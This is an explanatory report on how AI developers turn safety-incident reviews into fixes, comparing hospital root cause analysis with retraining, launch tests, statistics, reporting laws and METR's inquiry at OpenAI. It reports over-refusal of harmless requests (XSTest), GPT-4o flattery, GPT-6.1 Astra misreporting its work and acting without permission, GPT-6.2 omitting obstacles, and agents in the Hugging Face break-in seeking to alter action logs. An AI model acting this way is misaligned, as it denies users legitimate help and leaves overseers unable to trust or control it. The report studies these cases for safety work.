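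SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. SB 53 could therefore have protected Korbak if he told the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but it would not clearly have protected him if he told the investigators his company had hired.

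*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes two gaps in ordinary whistleblower law. First, the law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI staff aren't illegal yet. Second, almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 partly fills both gaps. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove, to a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

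A company could extend the same protection to its reviewers by contract, without waiting for Congress. The contract could also cover harms less severe than catastrophes and add the outside investigators the company appoints to the list of people staff may tell.

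## Turning findings into changes to the model and the product

A review can find the right causes and still change very little. A new protocol, training and a poster followed the cataract operation with the wrong lens, but another surgeon at the hospital still made the same mistake. Hospital investigations often recommend measures like these.

### What hospitals recommend

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues studied 302 root cause analyses (RCAs) from the American teaching hospital where staff kept leaving objects inside patients (*Our current approach to root cause analysis*, 2017). Only 106 of the RCAs proposed any solutions. The paper's text and table give a total of 499 solutions, though its abstract gives 731. The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of an existing policy (15.2%). Changes to the building or to software made up less than 10%. After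 a surgical team left a sponge inside one patient, the investigators decided that the policy for counting sponges was effective as written, and recommended re-emphasising it at staff meetings.

Kellogg and colleagues considered most of these actions weak but didn't grade them one by one. Two later studies did, using the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *action hierarchy*, which ranks corrective actions as stronger the less they depend on people's memory and care. The table applies the hierarchy to the cataract case. All the examples except the poster are invented.

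| Strength | Typical actions | In the cataract case |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Equipment that blocks the mistake, a simpler process, standard equipment | A cabinet that releases a lens only if its barcode matches the patient's record |
| Medium | Checklists, software changes, more staff, fewer distractions | A checklist that the team reads aloud before opening the lens |
| Weak | Training, warnings, double checks, new policies | A poster about double checks |

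*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses (RCAs) in the Australian state of Victoria. It rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak, and 72% of the RCAs contained no strong recommendation. Recommendations from Hong Kong's public hospitals were weaker. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded 760 recommendations from 214 reports there as 2% strong, 15% medium and 82% weak. Training and education alone made up 61%.

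Some of the difference between the two places may come from the grading. In the Hong Kong version, a new policy counts as weak but an improved policy counts as medium, and the same document could easily fit either group.

Kwok and colleagues blame the weak recommendations on investigators' lack of training, tools and expertise, and on the complexity of carrying out large changes. When investigators traced an error to someone's behaviour, they generally recommended telling staff about it. In one case, a patient got the wrong dose of an antibiotic after an unclear conversation between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators didn't explain in their report what had been unclear, and recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

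The hierarchy has less evidence behind it than its wide use suggests. It follows a rule from safety engineering that seems sensible: remove the hazard if possible, otherwise put a barrier in front of it, and only then warn people. But Kellogg and colleagues note that no trials had tested whether the solutions from RCAs work. Kwok and colleagues also graded what the reports recommended without checking what the hospitals did. That matters because a checklist that staff use every day is more useful than a better-designed cabinet that the hospital never buys.

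### Eight ways to change a chatbot

The hierarchy doesn't transfer directly to AI, partly because "training" means something different. Training nurses is a weak action because people forget, get tired and change jobs, whereas training a model changes every copy of it and the change doesn't wear off. But a trained model still makes the mistake some of the time, so training isn't a barrier that rules the mistake out.

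The table compares eight ways developers can change the model or the product. No study has settled how they rank, so the speeds are rough estimates and the ratings are a proposal.

| Lever | Speed | Reach | How long it lasts | Typical side effect | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product limit, such as removing a tool | Days to months | Everyone who uses the feature | Until someone lifts it | Innocent users lose something useful | Strong |
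| Test that blocks a launch | Weeks to build | Every later version | As long as leaders enforce it | Delays, and training aimed at the test | Strong, if it is hard to waive |
| Changed reward signal | Weeks to months | The model's behaviour on many topics | The life of the model | Unexpected changes elsewhere | Medium |
| New training examples | Weeks | Situations like the examples | The life of the model | Refusals of harmless requests | Medium |
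| Classifier threshold | Hours to days | Conversations near the threshold | Until people's language or behaviour changes | More false alarms | Medium |
| Rollback to an older model | About a day | Everyone using the new version | Until the next update | Old faults return | Medium |
| System prompt edit | Hours | One product | Until someone edits it again | Odd behaviour in unrelated chats | Weak |
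| Written behaviour policy | Days to weeks | Nobody, until staff apply it | Years | Rigid answers to unusual cases | Weak by itself |

*Product limits* are the closest equivalent to the cabinet with the barcode. An AI agent without permission to delete a customer's files can't delete them, even if it misunderstands a request. Limits on conversation are harder to design. A ban on discussing security cameras, for example, would unreasonably deny help to the thousands of people who want to install one.

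Most limits on conversation therefore work only as well as the software that decides when to apply them. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Users reacted strongly when testing began, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company was sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster. This routing deserves a medium rating because it doesn't protect a distressed person whom the detector misses.

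A *launch test* doesn't improve the model, but it rates highly because it stops the company from releasing the same fault again after everyone who remembers the incident has left. The best argument against this rating is that the test won't block a release if leaders can quietly ignore it. A company can partly address this by requiring a named executive to sign any waiver and give a reason. Engineers may also train the model to pass the test without fixing the fault, so the test needs fresh questions from time to time.

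The choice between reward signals and training examples depends on how general the fault is. If the model gives too little weight to earlier messages whatever the topic, a few hundred conversations about cameras probably won't fix it, but a reward for using the whole conversation might. By the logic of the hospital hierarchy, the reward should therefore rank higher. But its effects are harder to predict, as OpenAI found when a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. For a narrow fault, examples are safer. Neither deserves a strong rating, because both only make the failure rarer and the improvement may not carry over to the next model.

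Lowering a classifier's threshold creates a real barrier when the classifier can block a reply, but it can also add a lot of review work. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 50,000 unflagged ones scored just below the threshold, and 60 of them were harmful. Flagging them all would raise the number of harmful conversations caught from 900 to 960 out of 1,000, but every month it would add more than four years of reading for one person. The message about the night in the parked car would still go unflagged if it scored close to zero.

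A *rollback* is fast, and the company already knows how the old model behaves, so it would rank first during an incident. It gets only a medium rating here because it's temporary and can't help with a fault that the older version shares.

*System prompt edits* are like the reminder at the staff meeting, except that the model receives them every time, which is a fair argument for a medium rating. OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery within hours. However, an instruction can lose its influence in a very long conversation, and it doesn't protect customers who build products on the model with their own prompts. Somebody may also delete it because nobody recorded why it was there.

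A cautious system prompt can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues (2023) asked models 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with its standard system prompt, and far fewer without it.

A *written policy* comes last because it changes nothing until someone trains or tests a model with it. But the other changes work poorly without one. If the company hasn't decided what the model should say to the man in the harbour town, each engineer will train it towards a different answer.

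### Acting twice

The hospital hierarchy leaves out speed, which matters more for a chatbot because the same fault keeps producing harmful answers until someone fixes it. Suppose a model gives 30 harmful answers a month. A prompt edit would halve that number starting tonight, while retraining would cut it by 90% but take two months.

| Response | Harmful answers over six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 |
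| Prompt edit only | 90 |
| Retraining only | 72 |
| Prompt edit now, retraining later | 42 |

The weak action is clearly worth taking, but if complaints fall after the prompt edit, the retraining may lose priority. A team can guard against this by giving every quick fix an expiry date, when someone must either replace it or explain why it should stay.

### From a finding to a retrained model

If the harbour-town team decides to retrain the model, it first has to describe the behaviour it wants. It could write: "If earlier messages suggest that the user may hurt a particular person, don't help the user avoid being seen near that person, even if the latest question sounds ordinary. Help with any legitimate part of the request, and ask about the earlier messages." This is better than "Be more careful about security", which a model could satisfy by refusing to help a clinic owner choose a camera.

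Under this rule, the model wouldn't tell the man where the cameras usually point. It could suggest asking the clinic to post his belongings, and it would bring up the night outside his manager's house. OpenAI uses a similar approach, *safe completion*, in which the model declines the unsafe part of a request and helps with the rest where it safely can. Before going further, two people who didn't write the rule should use it to mark the same 50 replies. If they often disagree, the rule isn't ready.

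Next, the team writes examples that contain none of the user's text but follow the pattern behind the failure, which is a sign of danger, a gap, and then an innocent-sounding question. Software can combine ten relationships (a former manager, a neighbour, a teacher), ten places and six languages into 600 conversations. The team then writes a harmless version of each, with the same final question but a different history. In one, the user is a locksmith. In another, she is hiding from a former partner and wants to know whether the cameras will cover her walk to the car. Including the harmless versions trains the model to use the history, because from the dangerous examples alone it would mostly learn to avoid questions about cameras.

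Invented conversations tend to be too obvious. A writer who knows the lesson will make the threat clearer than the man did, so the old model may handle every example correctly. The team should run the dangerous examples through the old model and rewrite any that never cause the failure.

Training then usually has two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or existing models, as OpenAI explains in its account of how it updates ChatGPT. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the scores should now reflect the new rule. Developers normally mix new examples with a lot of ordinary material so the model doesn't get worse at everything else.

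The team also needs to test the model on examples it hasn't trained on. It is better to hold back whole categories, such as everything set in a school and everything in Portuguese, than a random tenth, because almost every conversation in a random tenth will have a near copy in the training data. Holding back those two categories removes 300 of the 1,200 conversations from training. If failures fall from 3% to 0.3% in the categories the model trained on but only to 2% in schools and in Portuguese, it has learned to handle conversations like its training examples but hasn't learned the general rule.

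The last step is to look for new refusals. Suppose users ask 500,000 harmless questions about security each month, and retraining raises the share that the model refuses from 2% to 6%, which adds 20,000 refusals. If harmful answers fell from 30 to 3 a month, the model now refuses about 740 more harmless questions for each harmful answer prevented. Most of the people refused will only be annoyed, but one may be the woman hiding from her former partner. The team should also test nearby subjects that the examples never mentioned, such as crime fiction and angry letters of complaint.

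### Why the user's own words should stay out

Training on the real conversation with a corrected final reply would be quicker. The main objection is *memorisation*, in which a model stores passages of its training text and can later reproduce them.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) recovered more than 600 passages of training data from a large amount of text generated with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Models are much more likely to reproduce a passage if it is repeated in their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times about a thousand times more often than one that appeared once.

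Both studies looked at general training on huge text collections, so their figures don't carry over exactly. But a set of corrective examples is small, and developers may train on it several times, which has much the same effect as repeating each example in the data. A flagged conversation is also full of unusual details. A stranger who asked the retrained model about a dismissed employee at a harbour-town clinic might get back part of the man's account of that night. Removing his name before training wouldn't help much, for the same reasons it doesn't make the transcript anonymous.

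Deletion also becomes harder. The company can erase a transcript after 90 days but can't easily remove its influence from a model that millions of people use.

Leaving the flagged conversation out of the training data also lets the team use it as a fair final test, by replaying the original inside the restricted store. If the model had trained on it, a good answer might show only that the model had memorized the correction.

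Flagged users write in slang, change the subject and contradict themselves in ways that invented users seldom do, which gives real text one advantage as training data. The case for using it is strongest for classifiers, which need to recognise real language and normally return only a score, so users have little chance to extract the text. The company should still restrict access to the classifier, since someone with a copy might be able to work out what it was trained on. For a public chatbot, invented examples usually work well enough that the company doesn't need to take the risk. If a company does use real text, it should at least give the finished model the first half of each conversation and have software check whether the model continues with the second half.

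### OpenAI's changes of October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, to self-harm and suicide, and to emotional reliance on the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), one of the more detailed public accounts of such a change, describes a five-step process: define the problem, measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, retrain the model and change the product, then measure again.

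The definitions were detailed guides to what good and bad replies look like. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by grading the model's. Around the same time, OpenAI also revised its written policy, offered crisis hotlines more widely, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

These conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% wrote explicitly about possible suicidal plans or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI measured the effects of its changes in three ways.

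| Subject | Bad replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Bad replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Good replies in an automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (677 replies graded) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (630 graded) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (507 graded) | 50% to 97% |

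All three measures improved for every subject, which is good evidence that the model got better by OpenAI's standards, but the size of the improvement is harder to judge. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns use GPT-5 from August, so readers can't use the clinicians' column to check the others. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model with different weaknesses would score better on such tests even if it were no better overall. The figures for real use avoid that problem but depend on OpenAI's software finding the right conversations, which the company admits is difficult.

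The clinicians also agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance, depending on how often they rejected replies. If they rejected half, two people guessing at that rate would agree 50% of the time, and the midpoint of the range, 74%, would be a moderate improvement. If they rejected only a fifth, guessing would produce 68% agreement, and 74% would be hardly any better.

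An automated score of 92% means that the grading software marked the model as following OpenAI's guide in 92% of cases. It can't mean that 92% of clinicians would approve, since clinicians often disagree about the same reply. A developer could train mainly on replies that the experts agree about and ask the experts to discuss the rest. Some disagreements will come from mistakes in the guide, and others from real differences in clinical judgment that a higher score can't resolve.

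OpenAI reported only small side effects. Of 13 categories of disallowed content, 12 improved and one, extremism, fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The side effect most worth measuring for this kind of change is too much caution with people who are merely sad or are writing a novel about psychosis, and OpenAI didn't report whether the new model had this problem.

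OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This change to its procedures may be one of the most durable parts of the update. In the hospital hierarchy, it is closer to fixing the equipment than to retraining staff.

### Giving the model the missing context

OpenAI's next round of changes is closer to the harbour-town case. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect a harmless-looking request with earlier signs of danger. The company also introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes about worrying things a user wrote in earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. If the man had mentioned the parked car in one chat and asked about cameras in another,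 such a note could have connected the two.

In difficult tests that each used one long conversation, safe replies rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm but only 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned separate conversations, the default model's safe replies rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% rise could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

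This time, the company checked ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about general quality, but the check could miss a small group of people whom the model now treats with unfair suspicion. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate summary about a threat could carry over into an innocent user's next conversation. The summaries are also another sensitive record the company has to protect.

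### Whether bad behaviour now stops a launch

At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's tests for deception and hallucination mostly tracked progress and couldn't directly block a launch. The company promised to change this, and it has since also built tests from real use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a hallucination test on cases users had flagged, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes a simulation of how the same model would behave on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

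In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

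The two faults may be connected to what made the model useful. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Training that rewards an agent for finishing the job could plausibly also reward it for not stopping to ask. If so, engineers couldn't fix the faults by adding a sentence to the system prompt without losing some of the persistence they wanted.

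OpenAI gave up a planned release of a more capable model over the kind of fault that it had previously only tracked. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision is the clearest evidence so far that the promise of 2025 had some effect.

It is still only one case, which Zeff calls rare. The reported comparison with the predecessor also leaves unclear how good a model has to be. A company that only requires each model to be no worse than the last could keep releasing models with the same serious fault. It could also let through small declines that each look like noise but add up to a large one. A fixed limit, such as no more than one false report per thousand tasks, would avoid both problems, though someone would have to justify the number.

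OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's own findings that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is also a failure of honesty, and it didn't stop the release. It may have been much milder than the problem in GPT-6.1, but the highlights Mowshowitz relays compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved. OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to manipulate into breaking their rules, and adjusted what they refuse before releasing them.

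A launch test also can't prevent harm that happens before launch. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, took place during an internal test. According to Ray, Jain wants models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. For models that act by themselves, some of the blocking tests therefore have to come earlier, before staff give the model tools and network access.

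## Checking the fix and reporting what was learned

After a fix goes live, most people first check the number of flags. Suppose that in the harbour-town case, flags fall by a fifth in the month after the company releases the retrained model. The drop is encouraging, but flags can fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

Flags may fall after retraining because the detector has changed. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the detector raised 10,899 flags, of which 900 were correct. If engineers cut its false alarms from 0.1% to 0.08% of harmless conversations, flags would fall by 18% even if the model did as much harm as before. If the retraining instead eliminated every harmful conversation, flags would fall by only 8%.

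The users may have changed too. The company has banned some of the people who asked such questions, and others have found wordings that the detector misses or moved to another chatbot. A burst of questions may also follow a news story and end when people lose interest.

Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next month is usually closer to average whatever they do. If a model gives 30 harmful answers a month on average, chance alone will produce a month with 42 or more about once in 45 months. A company that acts after a month with 42 should expect about 30 the next month, a fall of 29%, even if its fix does nothing. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A company that tracks 45 such kinds of failure will see about one spike like this a month on average, and will probably try to fix that failure.

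### What zero failures can prove

Suppose reviewers find 3 failures in 10,000 conversations before the change and none in 10,000 afterwards. This looks like complete success, but if the true rate had stayed at 3 per 10,000, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

If 10,000 conversations after the fix contain no failures, the new rate could still be as high as about 3 per 10,000 by the usual 95% standard. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean conversations. The old rate is also uncertain, since 3 failures in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000. Even if the change had no effect, all three failures would fall in the first period one time in eight.

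To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 3 to 1.5 per 10,000, the team needs roughly this many conversations from each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0003 + 0.00015) / (0.0003 − 0.00015)² ≈ 157,000

The old version should produce about 47 failures and the new one about 24. Those counts would show that the rate had fallen, but "halved" would be only an estimate, because the true reduction could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Larger improvements take fewer conversations to detect, and a 90% reduction needs only about 35,000 from each version.

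Reading 314,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take one person almost 30 years, so software has to do most of the counting. Reviewers should start with replay tests, where the failure is far more common, and then use live traffic to check that the improvement carries over.

### A fairer comparison

A company can release the new version to a random tenth of users and leave the rest on the old one for a few weeks, so that the news and the season affect both groups alike. Suppose each group had 30 failures per million conversations before the release, and afterwards the rate is 15 with the new version and 20 with the old. The fix reduced failures by a quarter, from 20 to 15. Somebody who looked only at the group with the new version would conclude that the fix had halved failures, but two thirds of that drop would have happened anyway.

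The company should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a version, because people return to old chats and the model may retain information from them. It should also count how many users had a failure, because twenty failures from one user are much weaker evidence than twenty from different users.

Giving the fix to only some users at first, so that the two groups can be compared, leaves most users with a known fault. For something like excessive flattery, a few weeks' delay seems acceptable. If the model is giving useful advice to people planning violence, the company should fix it for everyone at once and accept weaker evidence that the fix worked. Many companies already release updates gradually in case an update is bad, so the comparison often adds little delay.

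A good comparison can still measure the wrong thing. In OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update, for example, flattery counted in the new model's favour.

The detector also has to stay the same. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating detectors regularly, such as monthly or quarterly, and after every major change to the system. Recalibrating helps catch new kinds of harm, but it makes one quarter's flags hard to compare with the next. A company can recalibrate and still compare quarters if it keeps a copy of the old detector and runs it on conversations from both. It has to run the copy on the older conversations before they are due for deletion, but it can keep the counts after that.

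Even a frozen detector can give misleading results, because the retrained model may word its bad answers differently and a detector trained on the old ones may miss them. People should therefore read a sample of conversations from both versions, including some the detector didn't flag, without knowing which version wrote each reply.

The team should choose its measure of unwanted refusals before the release, just as it defines a failure before a replay. For example, it could decide to withdraw the new version if it refuses or politely avoids more than 3% of harmless questions about security, compared with 2% now. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes only about 3,800 conversations per version, so the team may see the side effect clearly weeks before the benefit.

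The end date also matters, because a team that stops at the first good result will adopt too many useless fixes. If a change has no effect and the team tests the results at five evenly spaced points, there is about a 14% chance that at least one test will look significant by a standard meant to allow 5%.

### Whether anyone makes the change

Sometimes there is no fix to measure because nobody carried out the recommendation. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of the actions their investigations recommend, and they note that hospitals have few incentives to follow up. If each action independently has a 60% chance of being implemented, a hospital will complete all four actions from a review only about 13% of the time. The rate may also overstate how much hospitals have improved, since a hospital could reach 70% by putting up all the recommended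 posters without buying the safer cabinet. No AI company appears to have published a comparable figure.

A follow-up record needs an owner, a date, a measure and a result for every action. The entries below are invented.

| Action | Owner | Due | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to use earlier messages | Head of model training | 1 March | Failures per 10,000 conversations, new version against old; refusals below 3% | Failures down from 3.0 to 1.4; refusals at 2.6% |
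| Teach the detector to recognise warnings that contain no threat | Detection lead | 1 February | Share of 200 unseen test messages that it flags | Up from 31% to 64%, with 9% more false alarms |
| Show case reviewers a summary of the whole history | Review tools manager | 15 February | Share of reviewers who notice an early warning in test cases | Not done; the manager left in January |

The last row is the most useful because without it everybody might assume reviewers now see the whole history. The owner should be one person with the authority to make the change. If "the safety team" owns an action, each member can reasonably think somebody else is doing it.

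Someone outside the review team should read the open entries every month. It can be right to drop an action, for example when another fix has made it unnecessary, but the owner should record the reason. The company should also repeat the measurement when it releases its next model, since the improvement may not carry over to it.

### Who should hear about it

The person who reported the problem should hear the outcome first, because, as Peerally and colleagues point out, poor feedback leaves hospital staff disenchanted. A user who reports a harmful answer needs only a short reply, such as "We reproduced this and changed how the model handles such questions on 1 March." If the company decided to change nothing, it should say so and explain why. The reply shouldn't mention other people's conversations.

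Case reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out, or they can't improve. But if they hear only about the dismissed flags that ended in violence, they will probably start escalating everything. It is better to show them a batch of old decisions that includes many with harmless outcomes and some mistaken bans.

Other teams may have the same fault in a product that nobody has complained about yet. The team behind a coding tool, for example, would learn more from a set of artificial test conversations and a sentence explaining that the model tends to ignore earlier messages than from an email about a man in a harbour town.

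Competitors could use the same tests, since companies train their models in similar ways. Unless companies share them, others won't learn the lesson, just as other airlines didn't receive United's warning about Dulles. Peerally and colleagues propose an accessible database of the safety measures hospitals have tried and the circumstances in which they tried them. An AI version would be valuable if it included the fixes that failed. Companies would have to leave out trade secrets and any wording that still gets past another company's safeguards.

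Public databases mostly collect incidents rather than fixes. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds cases in reputable news media. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from the public, and the AI Incident Database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection, so similar cases are hard to count. A flagged conversation reaches these databases only if someone outside the company hears about it or the company submits a version with the identifying details removed.

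### What regulators must hear

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that makes AI companies report certain incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | Large developers of such models | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition | Serious incidents |
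| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

SB 53 defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*. In the first, someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is a loss of control over the model that causes death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

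An earlier version of the RAISE Act used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition instead. The 72-hour deadline comes from the governor's announcement when she signed the Act in December 2025.

California requires a report to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish an anonymised summary every year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and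 Professions Code*.

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU has in practice delayed the reporting duty in Article 73 by postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moves those rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. It doesn't list Article 73 among the rules it postpones, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives the original start date of 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it has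 little to apply to until the postponed rules take effect. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for the reporting duty itself in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which seems the better reading.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of these reports. Many companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, instead of a national authority (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

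A separate duty under Article 55 has applied since August 2025. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) notes that developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty matters more for chatbots than Article 73 does, because chatbots usually aren't high-risk systems.

### What the duties leave out

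Very few flagged conversations meet any of these definitions. If the man in the harbour town broke into the clinic and wrecked it, California would not require a report. It probably would not have required one for the Tumbler Ridge attack either, because the number of casualties was below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The EU's definition is broader, since one death can be enough, but someone still has to establish that the AI system contributed to it.

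Near misses mostly fall outside the laws because the definitions depend on harm. The exception is California's fourth category, whose limits are unclear. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions during a test that wasn't designed to provoke this. That sounds like deception to avoid monitoring, but lawyers could dispute whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Because the reports are confidential, an outsider can't simply ask California whether OpenAI filed one.

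Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, however minor. Small harms can add up to a large one, and a regulator who sees only disasters will notice patterns late. But large AI companies would produce far more reports than a regulator could read. A workable compromise might be quarterly counts of each kind of near miss, plus detailed accounts of a few.

The deadlines also come before most learning reviews could finish. A company that has to report within 15 days will know roughly what happened, but it may not have replayed the conversation or found the contributing factors. California lets companies amend a report later but doesn't require them to. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that links initial, follow-up and final reports, and lets the company mark facts such as dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. This would discourage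 companies from naming a cause too early just to complete the form.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Even a complete company report describes only what the company found. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the inquiry worked.

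METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The researchers planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved.

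The extra visits made a big difference. At first, the researchers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They then tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to transcripts, and from this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They also discovered that a word they had thought referred to a project phase was an agent's name.

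Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Locking up the test's solutions, which The Decoder had described as the target of the break-in, therefore wouldn't remove the main reason for it.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents and sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that an action was malicious. A review team that uses AI to read transcripts should preferably choose a model from another developer.

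OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers were allowed to describe the terms of their access, and they state that no unexplained redaction was important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's goodwill for their next inquiry aren't fully independent.

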